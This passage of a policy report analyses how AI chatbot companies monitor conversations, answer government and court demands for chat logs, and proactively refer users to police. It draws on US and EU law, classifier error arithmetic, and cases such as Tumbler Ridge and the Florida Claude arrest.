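Under *Bridges*, a trivial intrusion does not become weightier because it affects many people, so 100 million trivial scans cannot be added up to outweigh four lives. But the 1,000 people wrongly reported each suffer a serious harm, so their number does count. On these figures, sending all 1,081 cases to the police would be disproportionate. The same reviewers' decisions could reasonably trigger a second review by specialists, since that harms an innocent user much less than a police visit. With 181 referrals, reporting becomes defensible if the threats are to life and the police know that more than half of the reports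 are probably wrong.

### How often people show signs of distress

The most useful published figures concern suicide and mental illness. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

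Those problems are far more common than planned violence in the example, and that changes the result. On a service with 100 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 150,000 people. The same classifier, with the same error rates, would correctly flag 135,000 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others:

| What the classifier looks for | People affected | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
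|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned violence (invented figure) | 100 | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Psychosis or mania (OpenAI's rate) | 70,000 | 63,000 | 99,930 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI's rate) | 150,000 | 135,000 | 99,850 | 57% |

A classifier that is good enough for offering crisis-line numbers can therefore be useless for finding attackers. An unwanted crisis-line number also only irritates a user briefly, while sending the police to somebody who is not in danger can do real harm. Cheon and colleagues cite a warning from 2019 research that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with the police or needless hospital stays.

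OpenAI's estimates call for some caution because the company measured rare events with imperfect tools. It acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that finding a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives. Even if a service had no suicidal users, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000 would report a rate of 0.1 percent. Human judgement is uncertain too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Rating replies differs from spotting danger, but that level of agreement gives little reason to expect reviewers to be right 99.9 percent of the time.

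No comparable figure for violence seems to be public. Companies have largely kept their criteria, referral volumes and error rates private, according to work by Christakis that Cheon and colleagues cite. Outsiders therefore can't fill in the table's most important cells.

### People who change what they type

Monitoring can also affect people whom no classifier flags. If they know someone may be watching, they may not ask a question that would have helped them. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*. Klass and the other German lawyers relied on the idea in 1978, and researchers have since tried to measure it.

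The best-known studies compare what people looked up before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures became public in June 2013. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, between January 2012 and August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of words the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising, but in June 2013 they dropped by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison, and the long-term trend turned downwards. Comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

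For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get the searcher into trouble, then compared Google search volumes in eleven countries before and after the revelations. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by about two points on Google's index. A later version of the study, covering the United States and its 40 largest trading partners, also found a fall in health-related searches. The fall in health searches matters for chatbots because people who stop looking up a symptom lose something even though they were never under suspicion.

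The two results differ greatly in size, and neither comes from an experiment. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have inflated traffic to the terrorism articles just before it fell. Wikipedia's view counts also don't show who stopped reading. Still, two different data sources moved in the same direction at the same time, which is fairly good evidence that the effect exists.

Both studies concern government surveillance, and a user may fear a company less than an intelligence agency. But chatbot companies pass some conversations to the police, and a chat is usually more revealing than a search. Promising that only software is reading may not help either. Ryan Calo's *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) reviews experiments in which people reacted to simulated observers regardless of how familiar they were with the technology, and even after the experimenters carefully explained that no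 person would see the results.

There is little direct evidence about chatbot users. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tran and colleagues, which found that users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. This evidence about attitudes doesn't establish that anyone has held back from typing something. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study like Penney's for chatbots, though companies could easily run one. For example, OpenAI changed its referral policy in 2026 after the Tumbler Ridge killings, and a tool such as Clio or Urania could count how many conversations touched on self-harm or violent thoughts in the months before and after the change.

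Even a small effect could matter. If 2 percent of the 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning kept quiet because they feared a report, 3,000 people a week would lose the chance of being pointed towards help. The studies of 2013 can't establish that the figure is 2 percent, but a company that assumes it is zero has even less evidence.

### Unequal error

An average error rate can hide the fact that one group suffers most of the mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They had learned the bias from the labels, so more data labelled the same way would not have removed it.

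Language can cause similar problems at several stages. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility reported in 2022 that, during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic and left up more harmful content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Both studies are older than the language models that now check chats, which handle dialects much better, so they are useful for deciding what to test but not for estimating how large the gap is today.

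Errors by software and reviewers can compound. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million users write in a language that the company handles badly. The classifier wrongly flags 3 in 1,000 of them instead of 1, and reviewers working from machine translations uphold 3 percent of the false flags instead of 1 percent.

| Group | Users | False flags | Wrong referrals | Risk of a wrong referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
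| Well-supported languages | 90 million | 90,000 | 900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Badly supported language | 10 million | 30,000 | 900 | About 1 in 11,000 |

A tenth of the users receive half of the wrong referrals, so each of them is nine times as likely as other users to be wrongly referred. The company's overall false positive rate of 1.2 in 1,000 would still look acceptable. Janjeva and colleagues include a question about communities with protected or sensitive characteristics, but answering it requires separate error rates for each language and group, covering both the classifier's and the reviewers' decisions.

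Collecting those figures also intrudes on privacy, because a company would need to know its users' ethnicity or religion to compare groups directly. It can avoid most of this intrusion by testing with invented chats in different dialects, or by asking volunteers. If the gap is large, the company can raise the threshold for a flag in the affected language, but it would then miss more real threats in that language. Hiring reviewers who speak the language reduces wrong referrals without this drawback.

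## Answering government and court demands for chat logs

When a company stores chats for its own purposes, the police and courts can compel it to hand them over. Prior authorisation works here much as it does for a phone tap, because the state wants a particular person's words and a judge can refuse. But some demands never go before a judge. In a lawsuit between companies, a judge may order the disclosure of millions of chats by people who have nothing to do with the case.

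### Subpoena, court order and warrant

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how the authorities can make a provider disclose a customer's data. Suppose detectives suspect that a man burned down his own restaurant, and they know he uses ChatGPT. The Act's central section, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, gives them three instruments:

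| Instrument | Independent approval | What the detectives must show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually none | That the records are relevant to an investigation | His name, address, payment details, network addresses and session times |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts that make the records likely to be relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the account, but not what he typed |
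| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause, and a precise description of what they want | His prompts and ChatGPT's answers |

Even the subpoena can reveal a lot. The session times might show that he was using ChatGPT at 3 a.m. on the night of the fire.

The table describes current practice, which is stricter than the Act. The Act requires a warrant for messages that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for material in a "remote computing service", the authorities can also use a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer, and they can sometimes delay the notice. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes replacing these rules with a single warrant requirement for all content.

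The authorities can also send the provider a preservation request without asking a judge. The provider must then keep the data it holds for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. If the man deletes his chats the next day, the provider still has a copy while the detectives apply for a warrant.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act covers two kinds of service: those that let people send and receive electronic communications, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues that chatbot companies fall into at least one of these categories. She notes that a federal agent seeking ChatGPT records cited the Act in his application, though she concedes he may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

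Lawyers at a 2026 privacy conference largely agreed with her, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. But they acknowledged that a court could rule otherwise because the Act's definitions are technical and outdated.

The Act's rule on remote computing covers content that a provider holds solely to give the customer storage or processing, and only if the provider is not authorised to access it for other services. A company that uses chats to train its models or choose advertisements could fail that condition. The user would then have to rely on the Act's other category or on the Constitution for protection.

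### The constitutional argument

The Fourth Amendment protects information that a person reasonably expects to keep private. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally lose that protection when they voluntarily give information to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a man had dialled. Read literally, the doctrine would leave every chat unprotected, because users voluntarily send their messages to a company.

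In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the government had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that people reasonably expect their stored emails to stay private, and that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional where it lets the government obtain them without a warrant. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) consider this the closest precedent for chats, because users also write prompts and entrust them to a provider.

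In *Warshak*, the court would not rule out that a user agreement could be broad enough to remove the expectation of privacy, such as one in which the provider says it will audit, inspect and monitor its customers' emails. Chatbot companies now publish similar statements, partly because the legality test requires them to be open about monitoring. A prosecutor could therefore cite these statements to argue that users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats. The best reply is the court's own comparison of email customers to hotel guests, who keep their expectation of privacy even though maids enter their rooms.

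In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police need a warrant to get a week or more of records showing where a person's phone has been. The factors behind that decision mostly support the same protection for chatbot users. A woman's location records may show that she visited a clinic, and her chats may also explain why. With either kind of record, the police can look back at little cost, as far as the company's retention period allows.

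The Court also stressed that location records were comprehensive and that people could avoid creating them only by giving up their phones. Those factors are harder to apply to chats, because some people confide in a chatbot every day while others use one twice a year, and everyone chooses what to type. The conference lawyers argued that chatbots are becoming as indispensable as phones. They also warned that a user's claim to privacy may weaken when an AI agent or plug-in passes the data to several other companies.

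### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which makes a company identify phones that were near a crime. Google first gave them anonymous location data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. The police looked more closely at nine of them and then asked Google to name three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

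In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the government's two arguments that no search had taken place: the location data covered only two hours, and Chatrie had voluntarily switched on Google's Location History, which only about a third of account holders used. The majority held that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

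That reasoning helps chatbot users most on whether they shared their information voluntarily, their weakest point under *Carpenter*. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory for defence lawyers, draws two questions from the judgment. The first is whether the information is sensitive and the user reasonably regards it as their own. The second is whether the user meant to let a third party see or use it. Chatbot users can easily answer yes to the first, but the second is more debatable when the third party is the one replying to their messages.

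But *Chatrie* concerned location data. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, wrote that the third-party doctrine still squarely covers a person's Google search history, though he doubted that the majority's limit would last. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found in May 2026 that no federal court appeared to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats. For now, the strongest argument for requiring a warrant combines the *Warshak* ruling on stored messages with the *Chatrie* ruling on sharing data with a company.

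The Supreme Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held that at least the warrant's second and third steps were unlawful, because the police, not a judge, chose whom to investigate further. She pointed out that the police had first asked for more data on all 19 people and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

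### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

A *reverse-prompt warrant* would require an AI company to identify everyone who typed a given prompt. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI came close to this. In 2025 an undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent was talking to the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites. The administrator described his ChatGPT use, including a prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and shared parts of the replies. The agent used these ChatGPT exchanges, which were unrelated to the crimes, to obtain a warrant for the account behind them. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

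Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers the warrant properly limited because the agent already had good evidence against one person, and the unusual prompt and long, specific replies made a mistaken match very unlikely. But she adds that a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably also produce a list of accounts.

Suppose somebody has poisoned a man with foxglove, and the police ask an AI company for every account used to ask about a lethal dose that month. If there are 1,000 such accounts, most probably belong to gardeners, worried parents and crime writers. Even if one belongs to the poisoner, the chance that any given account is the poisoner's is 1 in 1,000.

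Whether such a warrant is valid depends largely on what the police must have probable cause to believe. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that its warrant was valid because Google's database probably held information that would help solve the crime. The foxglove warrant might meet that standard, since OpenAI's database may well contain the poisoner's question. It fails if the police instead need a reason to suspect each person whose data they obtain. The second standard is more faithful to the Fourth Amendment, because almost any large database probably contains evidence of some crime.

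Courts have not settled whether police may use warrants to identify unknown suspects from company records. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to prohibit. State courts disagree about reverse keyword warrants, which identify people by what they searched for. Colorado's Supreme Court found a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution in *People v. Seymour* (2023). Pennsylvania's rejected a similar claim by John Edward Kurtz, whom investigators identified through his searches (Fortune, 2026).

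AI companies could make these searches much broader. A keyword warrant misses someone who phrases the question differently, but a language model could find conversations that ask it in other words. A company that keeps safety flags also has a list of people its software has marked as dangerous. No demand for such a list appears to be public. Companies should still expect one, which is another reason to delete the flags that their reviewers dismiss.

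Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests that demands for chat logs could grow quickly. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer such warrants.

Legislators could limit reverse searches before the courts do. Ohm's *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) proposes banning them by default and at first allowing only geofence warrants, under strict conditions, which would make reverse-prompt warrants illegal. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) favours model legislation that would allow reverse searches for serious felonies, with a judge's approval at each stage.

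### Independent approval in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter rule for records held by phone companies in *Prokuratuur* (2021). Estonian courts had convicted a woman of thefts, mostly of small sums, and other offences using location and call records that police had obtained with a public prosecutor's approval. The Court held that if such data allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, authorities may access them only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. It also held that a court or independent body must approve access in advance. The prosecutor did not qualify because she directed the investigation and could later bring the case to trial.

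American detectives can get the restaurant owner's session times with a subpoena, whereas under *Prokuratuur* an independent body would have to approve access to comparable phone records. But that ruling interprets the ePrivacy Directive, which probably does not cover ordinary chatbot conversations. A later judgment, *Landeck* (2024), is more helpful to chatbot users. It requires police to get independent approval before accessing data in a seized phone, except in urgent cases, and that data may well include a chatbot history. The Court based this requirement on the EU's general rules on police data.

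The EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one country send orders directly to a provider's office in another. A German prosecutor can order a provider to hand over details that identify a user, but a judge must issue or approve an order for the content of messages. Orders for content are generally limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for crimes such as child abuse and terrorism. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers services that store data for users if storage is a defining part of the service, so it arguably covers chatbots that save a user's chat history but may not cover those that don't.

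American warrants can also reach data that a US provider stores abroad. The Stored Communications Act gives the provider 14 days to object that disclosure would break foreign law. This applies only if the user is neither American nor living in the United States, and the user's government has a suitable agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. A provider with a French user would have to object on more general grounds.

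### Handling a demand

Suppose an immigration agency sends a chatbot company a subpoena for "all records" of a woman who organised a protest. The company should take five steps.

1. **Check validity.** Its lawyers confirm that the agency sent the demand, that a statute authorises it and that it identifies her account. A subpoena isn't enough for her chats.
2. **Narrow it.** They ask which records the agency needs and for which dates. The company might end up disclosing her name and a week of session times.
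3. **Challenge it.** If the agency is exceeding its powers or trying to punish lawful protest, the company asks a court to cancel or limit the demand.
4. **Notify her.** She needs time to object before the company discloses anything, unless a court or the law forbids telling her.
5. **Log it.** The company records the legal basis, what it disclosed and to whom, any objection, and when it must delete preserved copies.

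The third step can succeed even without a judgment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reports that the immigration agency ICE has withdrawn subpoenas after users challenged them in court or companies pushed back. The fourth step matters because the Stored Communications Act does not require the authorities to tell users when they obtain records, or when they use a warrant to obtain content, so the provider's notice may be the only one a user gets.

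In a government data request policy effective from January 2026, OpenAI covers much of this:

| Step | OpenAI's policy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Check validity | In the US, a subpoena or order for account records, and a warrant or equivalent for content | Some foreign orders may suffice without an explicit requirement of a judge's approval |
| Narrow | The demand must "unambiguously identify the user account(s)" and give a time period | The plural could admit a list of accounts |
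| Challenge | No general promise to go to court | Users must trust OpenAI's judgement |
| Notify | Before disclosure unless the law forbids it, and afterwards when a ban expires | OpenAI may withhold notice in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Log | No description of internal records | Outsiders cannot check individual decisions |

OpenAI's policy makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The policy is stricter for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, who are served by an Irish subsidiary. Irish authorities need a judicially authorised order even for account records. Other European authorities must normally go through government channels. OpenAI will have to revise that rule if the e-evidence regulation covers the company.

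In December 2025, EFF asked AI companies to insist on a warrant for chats and to promise to fight bulk orders in court, notify users in advance, and publish counts of the demands they receive. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant in the United States and covers most of the promise to notify users. Its most serious gap is that it doesn't commit OpenAI to fighting bulk orders. The policy's requirement that demands identify accounts gives OpenAI a good reason to reject the foxglove warrant, but a company can drop its own policy under pressure. If a judge has signed the warrant, OpenAI must comply unless it persuades a court to cancel it.

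### Strangers in a lawsuit

Civil litigants can often obtain chats without a warrant. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a lawsuit against four social media companies over a teenager's mental health. Defence lawyers obtained the teenager's ChatGPT history, including a question about his father's comments on a settlement. As a party to the case, he had lawyers who could object.

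The users whose chats became evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI had no such role. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The order stopped applying to most new chats that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved. One user tried to intervene and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused his request and replied that courts are not law enforcement agencies.

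The newspapers wanted the logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In December 2025 Wang confirmed an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and disclose only the relevant conversations, but she considered even those containing none of the newspapers' text to be relevant to its fair use defence. Within three months, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, further demands covered 108 million conversations.

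American civil procedure has its own proportionality rule, which requires disclosure to be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. Wang treated users' privacy as one factor and relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the chats. These safeguards do protect users, but a user's account of her divorce can still identify her after OpenAI removes her name.

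In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He said the chats differed from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. Five months later the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Chatrie*. That ruling limits what governments can do, so it doesn't overturn Stein's, but it weakens voluntariness as a reason to discount users' privacy.

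A strict necessity test would have asked whether fewer chats could answer the newspapers' question. OpenAI argued that 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If exactly 1 in 10,000 did, samples of different sizes would give these results:

| Conversations disclosed | Relevant ones expected | Margin of error on the relevant share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | About 20% either way |
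| 20 million | 2,000 | About 4% either way |
| 108 million | 10,800 | About 2% either way |

Going from 20 million conversations to 108 million would expose 88 million more to halve an error that is already small. The newspapers might have good reasons to want more, such as comparing different models or finding rare examples of long copied passages. Under a necessity test, they would have to give those reasons for each increase and explain why a neutral expert could not search the logs on OpenAI's own systems and release only the results.

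## Reporting users to the police without a request

An AI company can also send a chat to the police without being asked. This is called *proactive referral*. The company is the first to suspect the user, whereas with a warrant the police already suspect someone when they ask for that person's chats. No judge sees the case before the referral, and the user may first hear of it when officers arrive at their door.

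### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids a provider to disclose what its customers write, but makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A threat to property alone does not qualify, and the provider may disclose only messages that relate to the emergency.

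The exception allows companies to disclose but does not require them to. A company can read a convincing murder plan and not report it without breaking the Act. Cheon and colleagues therefore treat differences between American companies' policies as the companies' own choices.

The Act's definition of a government body includes only American ones, so a provider that wants to rely on the exception when the user lives abroad has a reason to go through the FBI. Other exceptions cover users' consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, and messages that seem to concern a crime and that the provider came across inadvertently, for example while repairing a server. This last exception hardly suits a company whose software searches for such messages. If a court decided that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, a company would not need an exception.

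The duty to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC is much stricter. It applies as soon as a company knows of apparent material, even if the image is decades old and nobody is in immediate danger. The difference makes sense because possessing such an image is itself a crime and a reviewer can usually recognise one, whereas a sentence about shooting somebody may come from a killer, a novelist or someone venting anger.

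Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. How far this duty applies to chatbots is unsettled.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Some employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the chats did not meet its threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the account, kept the conversations and told nobody outside the company.

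The user opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed it. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school, injured 27 other people and took her own life. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

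O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that in June the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". In April Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The software found the account and several reviewers recognised a danger, so the decision depended on the threshold or on how OpenAI's leaders applied it. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has published the chats. The provincial government asked for them, but OpenAI refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Judging the decision fairly would also require knowing how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar chats, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

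A report might not have prevented the attack. The police would have needed grounds to act and would have had to stay concerned for eight months. But the case shows that a ban is a poor substitute for a report when the danger is to people outside the service, because the ban only stopped the attacker from using one account.

### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report. According to investigators, Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, which went to a team of human reviewers because of their severity, and the team reported them. Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident. The sheriff said she later told deputies that she used AI like a "diary".

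On 30 September prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

On these facts the report to the police looks defensible, because the user named a target and mentioned a weapon in messages sent on successive days. The prosecution raises a different question, which is whether the messages fall under Florida's statute. It covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so it would not cover a threat written in a paper diary kept in a drawer. Cheon and colleagues say it is unclear whether text typed only to an AI meets such a requirement. A prosecutor could argue that it does because Anthropic's published policies allow staff to read flagged chats. On that argument, telling users about human review, as the legality test requires, would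 help to make their messages criminal.

Punishing someone for what she typed is also a separate purpose from preventing a shooting, and it needs its own justification. Cheon and colleagues propose that a court should review a referred chat before prosecutors use it to punish the user for the chat itself.

The two cases can't show that Anthropic has the better threshold, because nobody knows whether the woman in Florida would have hurt anyone.

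### San Francisco, Katzrin and Namyangju

According to *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026), the Florida conversation was at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) retells an earlier case reported by The San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the city's police the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. The man said he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

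The case with the most evidence outside the chat comes from Katzrin, in northern Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* reports that a 41-year-old man allegedly asked a chatbot how to deprive his wife of her freedom without bloodshed, and threatened to shoot her otherwise. He then asked it to delete the conversation. Police arrested him and seized his legally owned gun. His wife told them he had directly threatened to murder her. On 29 November prosecutors indicted him on two counts of making threats.

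Israeli police have not explained how they learned of the conversation. A commentary published by the Israeli news site Zman Yisrael, *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026), names the chatbot as Claude and attributes the arrest to a report by an AI company.

In South Korea, a man in his forties threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by courier, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). Anthropic gave his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. The police traced him through his IP address and went to his home in Namyangju, near Seoul, on 2 December, with a tactical unit on hand. They found nothing dangerous and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). He said Claude's answers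 had annoyed him and that he had been joking.

Eight days is far too long to take to respond to a real bomb, and a tactical unit is a heavy response to a threat that nobody had treated as urgent. The two police forces may have caused some of the delay, but Anthropic's four-day gap in San Francisco is hard to reconcile with an exception for urgent disclosures, unless the reviewers saw the message late.

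Another difficulty in the San Francisco and Korean cases is that the person reporting the threat worked for the target. Threats against AI companies can be serious. Brinsa mentions that guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby after he said an executive would be killed. But staff may well judge a threat to their colleagues more harshly than the same words about a stranger, so someone outside the company should review such cases when time allows.

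We cannot estimate an error rate from four cases that reached the newspapers, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that most reports will be about harmless people unless companies are extremely selective.

### How OpenAI's threshold moved

OpenAI has described its threshold for telling the police several times since the summer of 2025.

| Date | Threshold | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, internal decision | Credible and imminent planning | Known only from the later letter |
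| August 2025, public post | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police |
| February 2026, letter to Canada | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user does not discuss the target, means and timing | OpenAI said it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account |
| April 2026, public notice | Much the same | OpenAI told all its users about the more flexible rule |

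The words "imminent" and "credible" have hardly changed, but reviewers now need less evidence to apply them. If a user never mentions whom she would attack, how or when, a reviewer has to infer the danger from other signs, such as her mood or an interest in past shootings. This catches attackers who reveal little, but Cheon and colleagues warn that it may also lead a company to report people for what they might do rather than for plans their conversations reveal.

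O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it had apparently begun to revise them before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force, the company did not apply them to the account it had banned in June. A company that lowers its threshold should immediately decide whether to recheck old flags and how far back to go. Otherwise a government may make that decision for it after a tragedy, as Canada's AI minister tried to do.

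In its April notice, OpenAI also published the stages of review that lead to a report, and said that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users can therefore foresee roughly when OpenAI might call the police, but they don't have enough information to challenge a particular decision because OpenAI hasn't published its "structured criteria" for rating the risk.

### Eight criteria for a justified report

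Cheon and colleagues drew up criteria for deciding when a company may report a private chat. They started from three sets of American rules on disclosing confidential information: HIPAA's federal health privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists.

| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
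| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgement | Does a person decide, on facts in the conversation, using factors published in advance? | Required |
| Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company say what it shares, and share only what is necessary? | Required |
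| Later use | Does the state separately control use of the chat to punish the user for it? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria, and tell the user afterwards? | Publication required; later notice recommended |

A company cannot justify a report that fails a required criterion. It may depart from a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception published beforehand. The recommended criteria add protection, but a company can justify a report without meeting them.

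How strictly each condition applies mostly depends on how far the three sets of rules agree. All three require serious harm and an honest or factual basis for the belief, so both are required. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim. All three require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues make it presumptive because a user who has bought a weapon and scouted a location may not mention a date. Their exception applies when the means and preparations are concretely evident and a person has confirmed both an intention to attack and a realistic possibility of doing so.

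They would also refer cases of suicide risk to crisis or emergency services rather than the police. Suicide is not a crime in most countries, and they cite research showing that fear of forced intervention leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

In the Korean case, the criteria of severity and an identifiable target would not have protected a man who was venting, because a bomb at Anthropic's headquarters would be serious and the target was clear. That protection has to come from the fourth criterion, which would require a reviewer to ask whether anything in the chat suggested that he had explosives or was trying to get them.

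### What six companies publish

In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six companies with the researchers' criteria. They left out the criterion on later use, which is up to the state, and judged publication and later notice separately. That gave eight judgements for each company, or 48 in all. Three of the researchers made every judgement independently. They all agreed on 41 (85 percent) and split two to one on the rest. They were following guidelines they had written, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines are right.

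| Company | Grounds for disclosing without a request | Does it say that a person decides? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No |
| Meta | Emergencies, among other grounds such as fraud and the protection of property | No |
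| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | No |

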